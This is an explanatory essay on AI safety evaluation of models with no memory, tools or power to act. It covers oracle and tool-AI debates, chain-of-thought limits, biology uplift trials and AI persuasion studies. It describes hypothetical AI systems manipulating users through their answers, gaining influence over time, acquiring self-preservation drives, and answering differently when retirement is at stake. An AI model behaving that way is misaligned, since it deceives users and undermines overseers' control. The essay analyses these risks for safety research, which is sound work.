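# Evaluating the safety of language models that have no memory, tools or power to act

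## What does a restricted interface take away from a model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set through training. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The model is then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and coding assistants combine a model of this kind with other software, which lets it look things up, run programs, send emails or draw on earlier conversations.

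Safety evaluation is the work of finding out what harm a model could do, or help somebody do, ideally before release. In the simplest tests, an evaluator sends a question to a model with little or no added software and grades the answer. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, this was the main way of testing earlier language models, and tests that run over many steps have become more common as models have improved. But a developer can use the same weights in a chat window or in a program with access to a company's servers. The value of the simple test depends on what the surrounding software adds, so it helps to begin with a model with nothing added.

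### One call

A call is one run of a model, which takes in text and returns text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model computes again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length limit. One call can contain thousands of passes through the model, one for each token of output.

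A model's context window is the text it can take into account in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", distinct from the text used in training. OpenAI's guide for developers counts the input, the answer, and any reasoning the model writes before the answer toward the window's size limit. These limits have grown large, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives up to a million tokens for the company's flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

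The model keeps nothing after a call ends. It is stateless, meaning that its output in each call depends only on its fixed weights, that call's input and chance. In *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, the software developer crowecawcaw calls a language model a "pure function", a programmer's term for a procedure that always gives the same output for the same input and has no other effects. This is strictly true only if the random numbers used to choose tokens count as part of the input, since otherwise two identical calls can produce different outputs.

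Language models do not have to be stateless. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research designs, including Titans, that update some of their own parameters while in use. A model of this type would carry information from one call to the next in its parameters, so evaluators would have to redo much of their reasoning about stateless models for it.

A stateless model keeps its knowledge. Anthropic uses the term "parametric memory" for facts learned in training, which are stored in the weights and so are present in every call. The model may still know a good deal of organic chemistry, for example, even if it can't remember earlier users.

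### How a chat program makes a conversation

A chatbot appears to remember what a user told it five minutes ago because the chat program sends the model the entire conversation so far with each new message. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless" and illustrates the technique with a knock-knock joke. When the user answers "who's there?", the program sends that answer together with the opening "knock knock" and the model's own "who's there?", because the model would otherwise have nothing to connect the answer to.

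Developers can store the conversation history on OpenAI's servers and send an identifier instead. The model still retains nothing between requests, so the old text enters it again at every turn, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens each time. If every exchange adds a thousand tokens, the model processes about nineteen thousand tokens of old conversation on the twentieth request.

Anthropic's *Working with messages* notes that earlier turns in the history need not have come from the model, even when they are labeled as its own. A developer can write these turns and send them as the model's past replies, and a stateless model has no other record to check them against.

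### Five questions about an interface

It therefore helps to distinguish the model from the system that people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, makes the same distinction in its glossary, which describes a model as a program that "may form the core of larger AI systems". A scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around a model that supplies prompts, memory and tools and calls the model repeatedly. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reports a common formula, agent = model + harness, and adds that two products with the same model can feel completely different to use.

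An interface is everything that stands between the model and the rest of the world, and five questions describe it well enough for most purposes:

1. What enters the model's input?
2. What persists between calls?
3. What can the output do?
4. Who chooses the next input?
5. How many calls can there be?

Under a restricted interface, nothing persists, the output is text for somebody to read, and the model does not decide what comes next. The model also has no tools, so it cannot fetch information.

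A restricted interface may still let a person make the same call a thousand times, which can matter a lot when the person can recognise a right answer. If one call succeeds with probability $p$ and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ calls succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that finds a solution one time in ten will find it at least once in twenty calls with a probability of about 88 per cent. Evaluators call this quantity pass@k, and Anthropic notes that it diverges quickly from the chance that *all* $k$ attempts succeed. For example, a system that gets a task right three times in four gets it right three times running only about 42 per cent of the time. Pass@k is the relevant measure for someone looking for one working exploit, while a company with a customer-service bot cares about how often every attempt succeeds.

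### Memory inside a call

The loss of memory is the easiest effect of a restricted interface to overestimate, because a model can still write things down during a call and use them later in the same call.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a network of $L$ layers can do at most $L$ steps that each depend on the previous step's result. A longer input adds work that can be done in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps. Once the model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next pass, which can build on it. A model that writes two thousand tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, therefore runs two thousand passes in sequence.

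He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this into a theorem. They treat a single pass as a circuit of constant depth and define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any such shallow circuit could reach on it:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s)=\sup_{C\in\mathcal{C}_n(d,s)}\Pr\left[C(x,r)=y(x)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the length of the input, $d$ and $s$ bound the depth and size of the circuit $C$, $x$ is a random input, $r$ is a string of random bits and $y(x)$ is the right answer. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning and somebody replaces that reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a repeat of the question. He and his colleagues prove that the model's accuracy can then be no higher than the ceiling, however the model was trained.

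In one of their test tasks, a model must give the net result of rearranging five objects many times, each time in one of sixty permitted ways. Writing down the running result after each step makes the task trivial, but without those notes a model can do no better on long series than guess, with a one in sixty chance of being right. He and colleagues trained small transformers on series of 8 to 128 steps. Those that wrote out the running result solved every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Those without written steps succeeded only until the series became too long for their number of layers.

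Results on real mathematics are similar but harder to interpret. When He and colleagues erased the reasoning of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Nobody knows the ceiling for those problems. Some of the loss may also come from unfamiliarity, since the models were trained to answer after reasoning and here had to answer without it. The size of the drop is therefore weaker evidence than the theorem.

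Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), of Google DeepMind, study the same limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a network can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculate upper bounds on it for the company's Gemma 3 models. Some evidence seems to conflict with this limit. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) covers experiments in which models solved complex reasoning tasks while writing only dots, and others in which models followed several lines of reasoning in parallel. These results fit the theorem if a wide, shallow computation can handle the tasks, since only long chains of dependent steps have to go through the text.

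A stateless model can reason at length but may lose that reasoning afterwards, depending on the interface. Anthropic says that, for its Claude 4 models, the service removes earlier reasoning from the history when the user sends a new message but keeps it while the model is waiting for a tool result. OpenAI lets developers carry over reasoning from earlier turns with some of its models.

### The same model behind four interfaces

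Suppose a programmer runs a small web shop that sometimes charges a customer twice, and she wants a language model to find the bug. The model's weights stay the same throughout the example.

(a) In a single call, she pastes in four hundred lines of payment code and describes the problem. The model can reason through the code and may well suspect the right fault, which is that two requests arriving at nearly the same moment can both pass the check for "already paid" before either has recorded the payment. It can also propose a repair, but it sees only the lines she pasted and can't check whether its suspicion is correct. If the fault is in a file she left out, the model may give a wrong answer that still reads well.

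(b) In a chat with history, the programmer tries the repair, finds that the double charges continue and pastes in the error log. The model can now drop its first idea in light of the evidence. They can repeat this cycle of guess, experiment and correction, but she carries out each step herself, so the work goes at her speed and she can refuse any step that looks foolish.

(c) With saved notes and search, the model can continue work from an earlier conversation. Anthropic says that in its products the model writes a note in one conversation, and the software puts the note into the input at the start of another. On Thursday the model starts with "the lock on order numbers did not help" in its context, although its weights store nothing from Tuesday. (A programmer could get much the same effect in a plain chat by pasting in Tuesday's answer.) Search lets the model choose some of its own input,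 because it can request the file she forgot or look up a known defect in the payment library. Its output also starts to have slight effects, since a search query goes to somebody else's computer and a note shapes later calls.

(d) As an agent, the model can run the program by requesting tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own". The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its settings. Ordinary software carries out the operation, then calls the model again with everything so far plus the result, and repeats this until the model stops asking for tools. In the web shop, the model could write a test that sends two payments at once, see it fail, edit the code and run the test again, forty times if necessary, without the programmer present.

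| Interface | What enters | What persists | What the output can do | Who chooses the next input | How many calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Single call | The code she pastes | Nothing | Inform her | The programmer | One |
| (b) Chat with history | Code and conversation | The conversation | Inform her | The programmer | One per message |
| (c) Notes and search | Also notes and search results | Notes, across conversations | Also fetch text and save notes | Programmer and model | Several per message |
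| (d) Agent | Also results of running the code | Also changes to files | Also run and alter the program | Mostly the model | As many as the scaffold allows |

Only (a) is a fully restricted interface. The step to (d) most changes what can go wrong, because an error in the model's text now becomes an error in the shop. If the test ran against the live payment system, it would charge real customers, and later steps would build on the mistake. Success is also judged differently. In Anthropic's example, an agent that reports a flight as booked has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

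How much better the model gets at finding faults from (a) to (d) has to be measured, and it differs by task. But the model has some of the skill from the start. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful examples of using particular tools, including ones for running commands and editing files. A restricted interface disconnects those tools, but what Claude learned from using them remains in its weights.

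### The evaluator's vocabulary

A capability is something a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is something it tends to do when it has the choice. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains, so it has the capability without the propensity. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties capabilities to performance "in specific conditions", and the interface is one of those conditions. For example, the system in (d) can confirm a fault by experiment, but the model in (a) can't.

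Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability in a test, through better prompts, a better scaffold, fine-tuning (a little extra training) or more computation. An evaluator who does this badly will report that a model can't do something it can. The difference between the model's measured capability and its full capability is called the elicitation gap.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with the resources they would otherwise have. If thieves could already find the double-payment fault in a web shop in ten minutes with a search engine, a model that finds it in nine gives them almost no uplift. A threat model describes who or what could cause which harm, and by which steps. It has to be more specific than "An AI could be bad for web shops". For example, a thief with no training in security pastes stolen payment code into a chatbot, learns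 of the timing fault and uses it to get refunds for payments he never made. An evaluator can go through these steps and ask at which ones the model makes a difference.

That thief needs only interface (a), as long as he does the rest himself. So the first question is whether a bare model poses a risk when it can only answer. The second is what an evaluator learns from testing it that way about interface (d), which someone else can build around the same weights a month later.

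## Why might a model that can only answer be safe, and does the argument hold?

A model behind a restricted interface seems to lack most of what a program would need to do serious damage. The argument for its safety goes like this:

1. An AI system can cause serious harm of its own accord only if it has a lasting aim, knowledge of its situation, persistence over time and a means of acting.
2. A restricted interface removes persistence, since nothing carries over between calls.
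3. It removes the means of acting, since the output is text for somebody to read.
4. It limits knowledge of the situation to what the weights and the current input contain.
5. So a model behind a restricted interface cannot cause serious harm of its own accord.

Premise 1 requires all four conditions at once, so it is enough to rule out any one of them. If $H$ is serious harm of this kind, and $A$, $K$, $T$ and $M$ stand for the aim, the knowledge, the persistence and the means, then

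$$\Pr(H)\le\min\{\Pr(A),\Pr(K),\Pr(T),\Pr(M)\}$$

This property is convenient because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights, but a competent programmer can read a scaffold's source code and see whether it saves notes or runs commands. If the interface really makes $\Pr(T)$ or $\Pr(M)$ tiny, an evaluator can ignore $A$, even if the model has terrible aims.

But the phrase "of its own accord" leaves out people who use the model's answers to do harm. The thief who pastes stolen payment code into a chatbot already has an aim, a memory and the means to act, so he needs only an answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a question-answering AI could give its operator immense and possibly illegitimate power, even if it worked exactly as intended (quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*). The argument also leaves out honest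 mistakes, such as when a model states the wrong dose and a nurse believes it.

Some harms occur without anyone intending them. Gwern's example is route-finding software, which only displays directions. When thousands of drivers follow those directions, they can produce Braess's paradox, in which each driver picks the quickest available route and all of them end up slower. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for an AI that pursues something against people's wishes, but false for serious harm in general.

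Even for the harms the numbered argument covers, people who call an answer-only system safe may mean that it has no aims, that it has aims but can't pursue them, or that nobody will give it the means to pursue them. The argument is only about whether a model could pursue an aim. It's easy to defend one of these claims with evidence for another, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Aims without the means to pursue them

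Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They had in mind a system more intelligent than any human, with possibly flawed goals, and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Much of the difficulty is that an answer affects the world whenever somebody acts on it. Bostrom noted that an oracle might, for example, steer its users towards easy questions or bring about changes that make the world easier to predict.

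So premise 3 is too strong. In the single-call version of the web shop, the model couldn't edit the payment code, but the programmer edited it because of what the model wrote. The people who read a model's answers, including the evaluators who read them before release, are as much a part of the boundary around it as the software.

How well a reader can act as a barrier depends largely on whether checking an answer is easier than finding one. Anybody can multiply two numbers to confirm a factorisation, and the programmer can run a test that sends two payments at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, gave an example that is far harder to check, in which a system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. No human can confirm just by thinking that the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could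 test the folding, but that test wouldn't reveal every other effect of the protein.

Readers also get tired and come to trust the model. Gwern expects people to check less the more they use a system, until they carry out its suggestions without thinking. He also cites Armstrong's point that a summary can omit the one drawback its reader would have cared about. How much text alone can influence people is an empirical question, but the argument can't rest on the assumption that it has no influence.

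Premise 2 has a different weakness, because every call uses the same weights. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to recommend its maker's products whenever somebody asks for advice. A single call does little, but a million calls push a million people in the same direction, with no memory and no coordination between them. The tendency works like a lasting aim because the same cause produces it afresh each time. (Users can also carry text from one call to the next, which is a separate problem.)

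In an online debate in early 2023, two participants argued about how much safety statelessness provides. The defender of stateless systems stressed that such a model has no running score to try to raise, such as a count of satisfied users. And since the whole state of a conversation is readable text, a different model could take over halfway through, which would make it harder for any one model to follow a long plan.

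The other participant hesitated to call such a system a general intelligence, since it would lack memory and every human ability that builds on memory, but described how it could still gain great influence. The example was a ChatGPT with human-level skill, no memory between sessions, and nothing worse than a disposition to be helpful. People ask it for advice, including employees of the company that makes it. It often recommends that they use it more, because it is helpful, and suggests ways to improve it. After ten years it might shape much of what the world does, although no single session contained a plan to bring that about.

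The defender replied that the users would be the ones acting. That may settle who is responsible, but as the other participant pointed out, it doesn't change what happens. Whether the model should be called a "general intelligence" matters even less. If the term requires memory, then no bare model qualifies, but the model's million answers still have the same effects.

Premise 4 holds up better, with some qualifications. A model's weights contain a great deal of information about how companies, laboratories and people work, and an input can reveal more than its author intended. Four hundred lines of payment code, for example, will probably show which provider a shop uses. But under a restricted interface, the model gets feedback only if a person chooses to supply it. Otherwise it can't find out whether the repair worked, whether the programmer believed it, or whether she has since sold the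 shop, so it can't carry out any scheme that needs correction along the way.

Restricting a model to answering makes long, adaptive schemes hard, but it does much less to prevent a single harmful answer or the same bias repeated across many users. Testing how far the restriction helps requires evidence about the deployment more than the model. An evaluator can inspect the code and logs to see what persists. She can also test how readers respond by mixing deliberately flawed answers with sound ones and counting how many of the flawed ones people act on. If most readers act on the flawed answers, the model can affect the world through them. The result applies only to the readers and interface tested.

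### Systems without aims

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, went further and proposed a system with no wants at all. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky belonged to and that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. Karnofsky wrote that people who discussed oracles usually pictured an agent trapped in a box, or one carefully designed to want to be helpful. He based his own proposal on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If the user dislikes the route, she changes the settings and gets another, and the software has no reason to trick her.

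Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by what each does after a calculation. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can make the system explain the action instead of executing it. He thought people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since most software already does. If a tool needed more data, it could explain why, and people could decide whether to collect it.

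*Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit with a system asked to "prevent human suffering". It comes up with two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who sees both on a screen will pick the right one, provided she can tell which is which. One early commenter on Karnofsky's argument imagined a tool that works out how to achieve "peace on earth" and asks its user to press Enter, and two years later no people are left.

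Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky focused on the step where the tool explains its plan. Somebody has to turn the instruction "describe the plan to the user" into a procedure that chooses one description over another. If the procedure favours descriptions that leave the user with accurate beliefs, it is selecting outputs for their effect on a person's mind. If it favours descriptions that lead to good results, a false description can score well whenever it gets the user to do the right thing. Either way, the system again has something like an aim, directed at the user. Yudkowsky also argued that a planner good enough to beat human experts would have too many possible actions to score them all. It would need powerful search methods, and much of its internal structure would resemble an agent's. He allowed that a tool might still turn out to be the best design, but argued that building one safely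 would take the same expertise as building a safe agent.

A language model only partly fits Karnofsky's picture. The scaffold separates text from execution, but the model contains no list of scored options to inspect. The same weights produce both the recommendation and its explanation, so a user who asks why gets more of the kind of output she was trying to check. Karnofsky conceded that some routes to advanced AI might rule out a tool mode, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind. A network trained on an enormous amount of human writing isn't such a copy, but it is much closer to one than Google Maps is. Gwern writes that he considered planning inside a tool a mostly theoretical worry until he saw GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, imitate agents after being trained only to predict text.

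In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that current models may acquire aims and propose changing the training methods that cause this. They argue that imitating human text can give a model human drives such as self-preservation, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can teach it to pursue those results in ways nobody intended.

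Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, in which a world model generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They expect the system to become safer as it grows, whereas they expect agents to become more dangerous. One of several precautions they list against agency emerging is to avoid any persistent recurrence, inside or outside the system, which is close to the statelessness of a bare model.

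LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, has since developed this idea more formally. Its central document, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), describes a system called the Predictor, which estimates probabilities. The proposal relies on two changes, the first of which is to the training data. Where an ordinary model trains on the sentence "our product is safe", the Predictor trains on a record that a particular company stated this on a particular date. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the record is evidence that the company made the statement, and that whether the product is safe is a separate question. The Predictor can therefore learn from what people write without adopting their claims and motives.

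The other change is to the reward. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls it "consequence invariance". Training rewards the Predictor only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, never for what its answers cause in the world. The safety argument is that the Predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers to cause serious harm, and nothing in the training pushes towards that. Under stated conditions, the chance of producing a dangerous Predictor by accident would therefore be extremely small.

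If the conditions hold, this result is a much better reason to believe that a system has no aims than Karnofsky had. But it applies to a training method, whereas people restrict a model's interface after training. An ordinary chat model has already learned from human text and then from rewards for answers that people liked, and removing its tools doesn't undo that training. Developers also can't simply apply the method to the models they have. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that approaches of this kind mostly avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the standard recipe for leading models. In the long-term plan for Scientist AI, developers would train the main parts from scratch. Only experiments can show whether a large network with finite training comes close enough to the ideal Predictor.

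Even a perfect Predictor can be used as part of an agentic system, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent this. The Predictor's designers intend some use of this kind, as a guardrail that estimates the risk of an action before software allows it. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agentic scaffold proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The same forecasts could presumably help a less scrupulous operator choose the most damaging patch. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that a safe method still needs strong governance because it could fall into the wrong hands.

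The most important evidence that an existing model has no aims is its training history, especially what the developers rewarded. Consequence invariance also suggests a test. An evaluator could ask the same factual question many times and vary only what will follow from the answer, so that in one version a "yes" leads the company to retire the model and in another it leads to nothing. A model with no stake in the outcome should give the same probability each time, so answers that shift suggest that it has one. Consistent answers are evidence only about the questions asked, and a model that recognised the test might pass it anyway. Good behaviour in a chat window is weaker evidence still, since a model with aims could also produce it.

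### Who would connect the tools?

Even if a bare model is safe enough, there are strong commercial reasons to attach tools to it. Gwern's economic argument is based on the time that human review takes. If a human reviewer accounts for a share $h$ of the time a task needs, speeding up the rest can make the whole task at most $1/h$ times as fast. For example, if a trading firm's human overseer takes up half of the time for each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed.

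The pressure to remove human review grows as models improve. Suppose a model writes a repair for the web shop in one minute and the programmer takes five minutes to check it. If automatic tests that take no time replaced her check, the work would go six times as fast. If the model then became ten times faster, each repair would take five minutes and six seconds with her check and six seconds without it, so removing the check would make the work about fifty times as fast. At some point a shop owner will question whether her check is worth the delay.

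People who review a model's answers may prevent mistakes for a while. Gwern describes how the human role changed in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games. Chess favours the machine because the rules are fixed and the result is clear. A reviewer adds more where the goal itself is in doubt, as it often is in a business.

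Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can by only answering, so with enough data it should never do worse. It can do better when it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, and what to look up. His best-known example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and surpassed all human players only after playing against itself.

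This second argument mixes evidence about how models are trained with evidence about how they are used. AlphaGo's self-play took place in training, and a developer can train a model through action and then put it behind a restricted interface. AlphaGo is therefore a reason to expect that the best question-answering models will have learned by acting, which makes it harder to believe that they have no aims. Gwern's case that people will use them as agents has to rest on his other examples, in which a system works better because it can search or store notes during the task.

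Karnofsky anticipated part of this. Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe agents, and that the right response was security measures to stop them. This is a fair point against the Singularity Institute's research programme, but it gives little reassurance about the restricted interface. It also assumes that only reckless people would want an agent, when a shop owner with a software bug to fix would also want one.

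In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler objects that studies of superintelligence have usually imagined a single mind with goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services with bounded tasks. Gwern lists this work as the opposing case to his own, because Drexler argues that narrow tools will win commercially despite the advantages of agency. A shop might then buy one service that finds faults and another that tests repairs, and need no general agent. But bounded services can still take actions, and if software passes the output of one straight to the next, the shop has removed the programmer without buying an agent.

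The engineering reply from the 2023 debate has a similar gap. The defender of stateless systems pointed out that large software companies already prefer stateless components, because accumulated state causes failures that are hard to predict. The other participant found this mostly convincing, but still expected people to want assistants that remember them. Companies do build reliable systems this way, but they keep customers' data in a database next to the stateless component, and the system as a whole can still remember and act.

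Gwern expects three things to slow the spread of agents without removing the commercial pressure to build them: regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the worry that many identical systems might fail together. Bengio thinks this pressure rests on a mistake. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, from June 2025, he says people face a false choice when told they must accept agents to get the benefits of AI, because a system that only predicts could also speed up science. Even if he is right about science, companies may still prefer agents. The same article describes OpenAI and Google as investing heavily in them, and half a year later, according to Infobae, Bengio recognised that most leading laboratories were still pursuing them for quick profits and lower costs.

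The general prediction that nobody will give models the means to act has already proved wrong. Companies sell coding agents, and Anthropic trains Claude to use tools before anybody has decided where it will run. An operator can still make the narrower promise that a particular copy of the model will stay behind a particular interface. Judging that promise requires knowing who holds the weights, who can change the scaffold, and what they would gain by changing it.

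## What harm can a model do through text alone?

A model behind a restricted interface does harm only when a person does something with its text. That person may already intend harm and want help. The text may persuade her to do something she would otherwise have rejected, or make her worse if she is already unwell. She may also trust a wrong answer. The evidence on these possibilities is very uneven, partly because researchers can test persuasion on paid volunteers, for example with an argument about the monarchy, but can't ethically try to make anyone delusional.

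### Help for someone who intends harm

Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial, in which they assign people by chance to work with or without a model and count how many succeed in each group.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five tasks that together stand in for virology work with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Of these people, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which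 supplies to pick. The staff who graded the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is

$$RR=\frac{4/77}{5/76}\approx 0.79$$

where 1 would mean that the models made no difference. But with nine successes in total, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models that cut a novice's chances to a quarter and with models that more than double them.

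The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. So few people succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore pooled all five tasks in a further analysis. It suggests that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85 per cent that the true figure is above 1. It would be wrong to multiply 1.4 by itself for each further task, since the same analysis gives only 1.32 for the three core tasks together. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The effect looks modest, but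 consistent enough to take seriously, though it rests on an analysis that the researchers chose after the trial.

Participants' difficulties help explain the small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from text. On one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong supplies. People with models made their first requests sooner, but got them right about as often as people without. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

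The trial can't show that the models of 2026 are safe, since it couldn't rule out a doubling even for the models it tested, which are now more than a year old. Its participants were also novices with four hours of training in how to use a model. People with laboratory experience might ask better questions and notice more of the model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case, or what models could do with more scaffolding and tools.

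The trial also doesn't show that newer models are dangerous. The estimate of 1.4 may be due to chance, and the participants started with an equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to obtain. Even a large effect would have shown only that novices learn laboratory skills faster with a model, and an attack would take several more steps.

The same generation of models helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without models were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

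These groups were small. Ten people without a science background did the written problems, alternating between working with models and without them, while 47 people who could program mostly did one long task each. Still, a fourfold gain is hard to explain by chance. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting as much help from the models as they could have.

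The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the most likely reason for the gap is that text helps most when the work itself consists of text. If so, a bare model's score on written biology questions may be a much better guide to what a novice can answer in writing than to what he can do in a laboratory. The thief who pastes stolen payment code into a chatbot carries out his whole plan on a computer, so fewer of its steps depend on skills that a written answer can't convey. This is a reason to expect more uplift for some computer crime than for laboratory work, although neither experiment tested this.

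A model's lack of memory and tools limits the harm it can do less than one might expect, because the person using it can supply both. For example, a participant who came back on Wednesday could type in what had gone wrong on Tuesday.

### Persuasion

The argument about oracles did not settle how far text can move a reader who doesn't already want to do what it recommends. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with either an AI model or a human, who tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with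 a model about something non-political.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary internet users to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift against control (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
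| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models moved opinion by roughly 13 to 14 points, depending on how the researchers pooled the experiments. During coaching, debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

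The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 17 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 6 pence more. The fundraisers' firm had collected for the charity for seven years.

The models' lead over the coached debaters seems to come from the length and speed of their messages. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead disappeared (the estimate was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

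The interface restriction that reduced the models' advantage was a limit on the length and speed of their replies. The models needed the history of the current conversation, but they didn't need to send anything or carry a plan from one conversation to the next. An operator could impose the same limits, but that would only bring a model down to the level of a very good debater, and it would annoy users who want long answers.

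The human persuaders were also at a disadvantage because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of their messages. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better outside the experiment.

Personal details about readers might make the models more persuasive, but the models could persuade without them. Hackenburg and colleagues describe instructing the models to supply information, and mention no such details. This fits an earlier and larger study. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes that study as covering 19 models, more than 700 political issues and over 76,000 participants. According to The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*, the volume of information in the study mattered more than personalisation or psychological tricks, even when some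 of the information was false.

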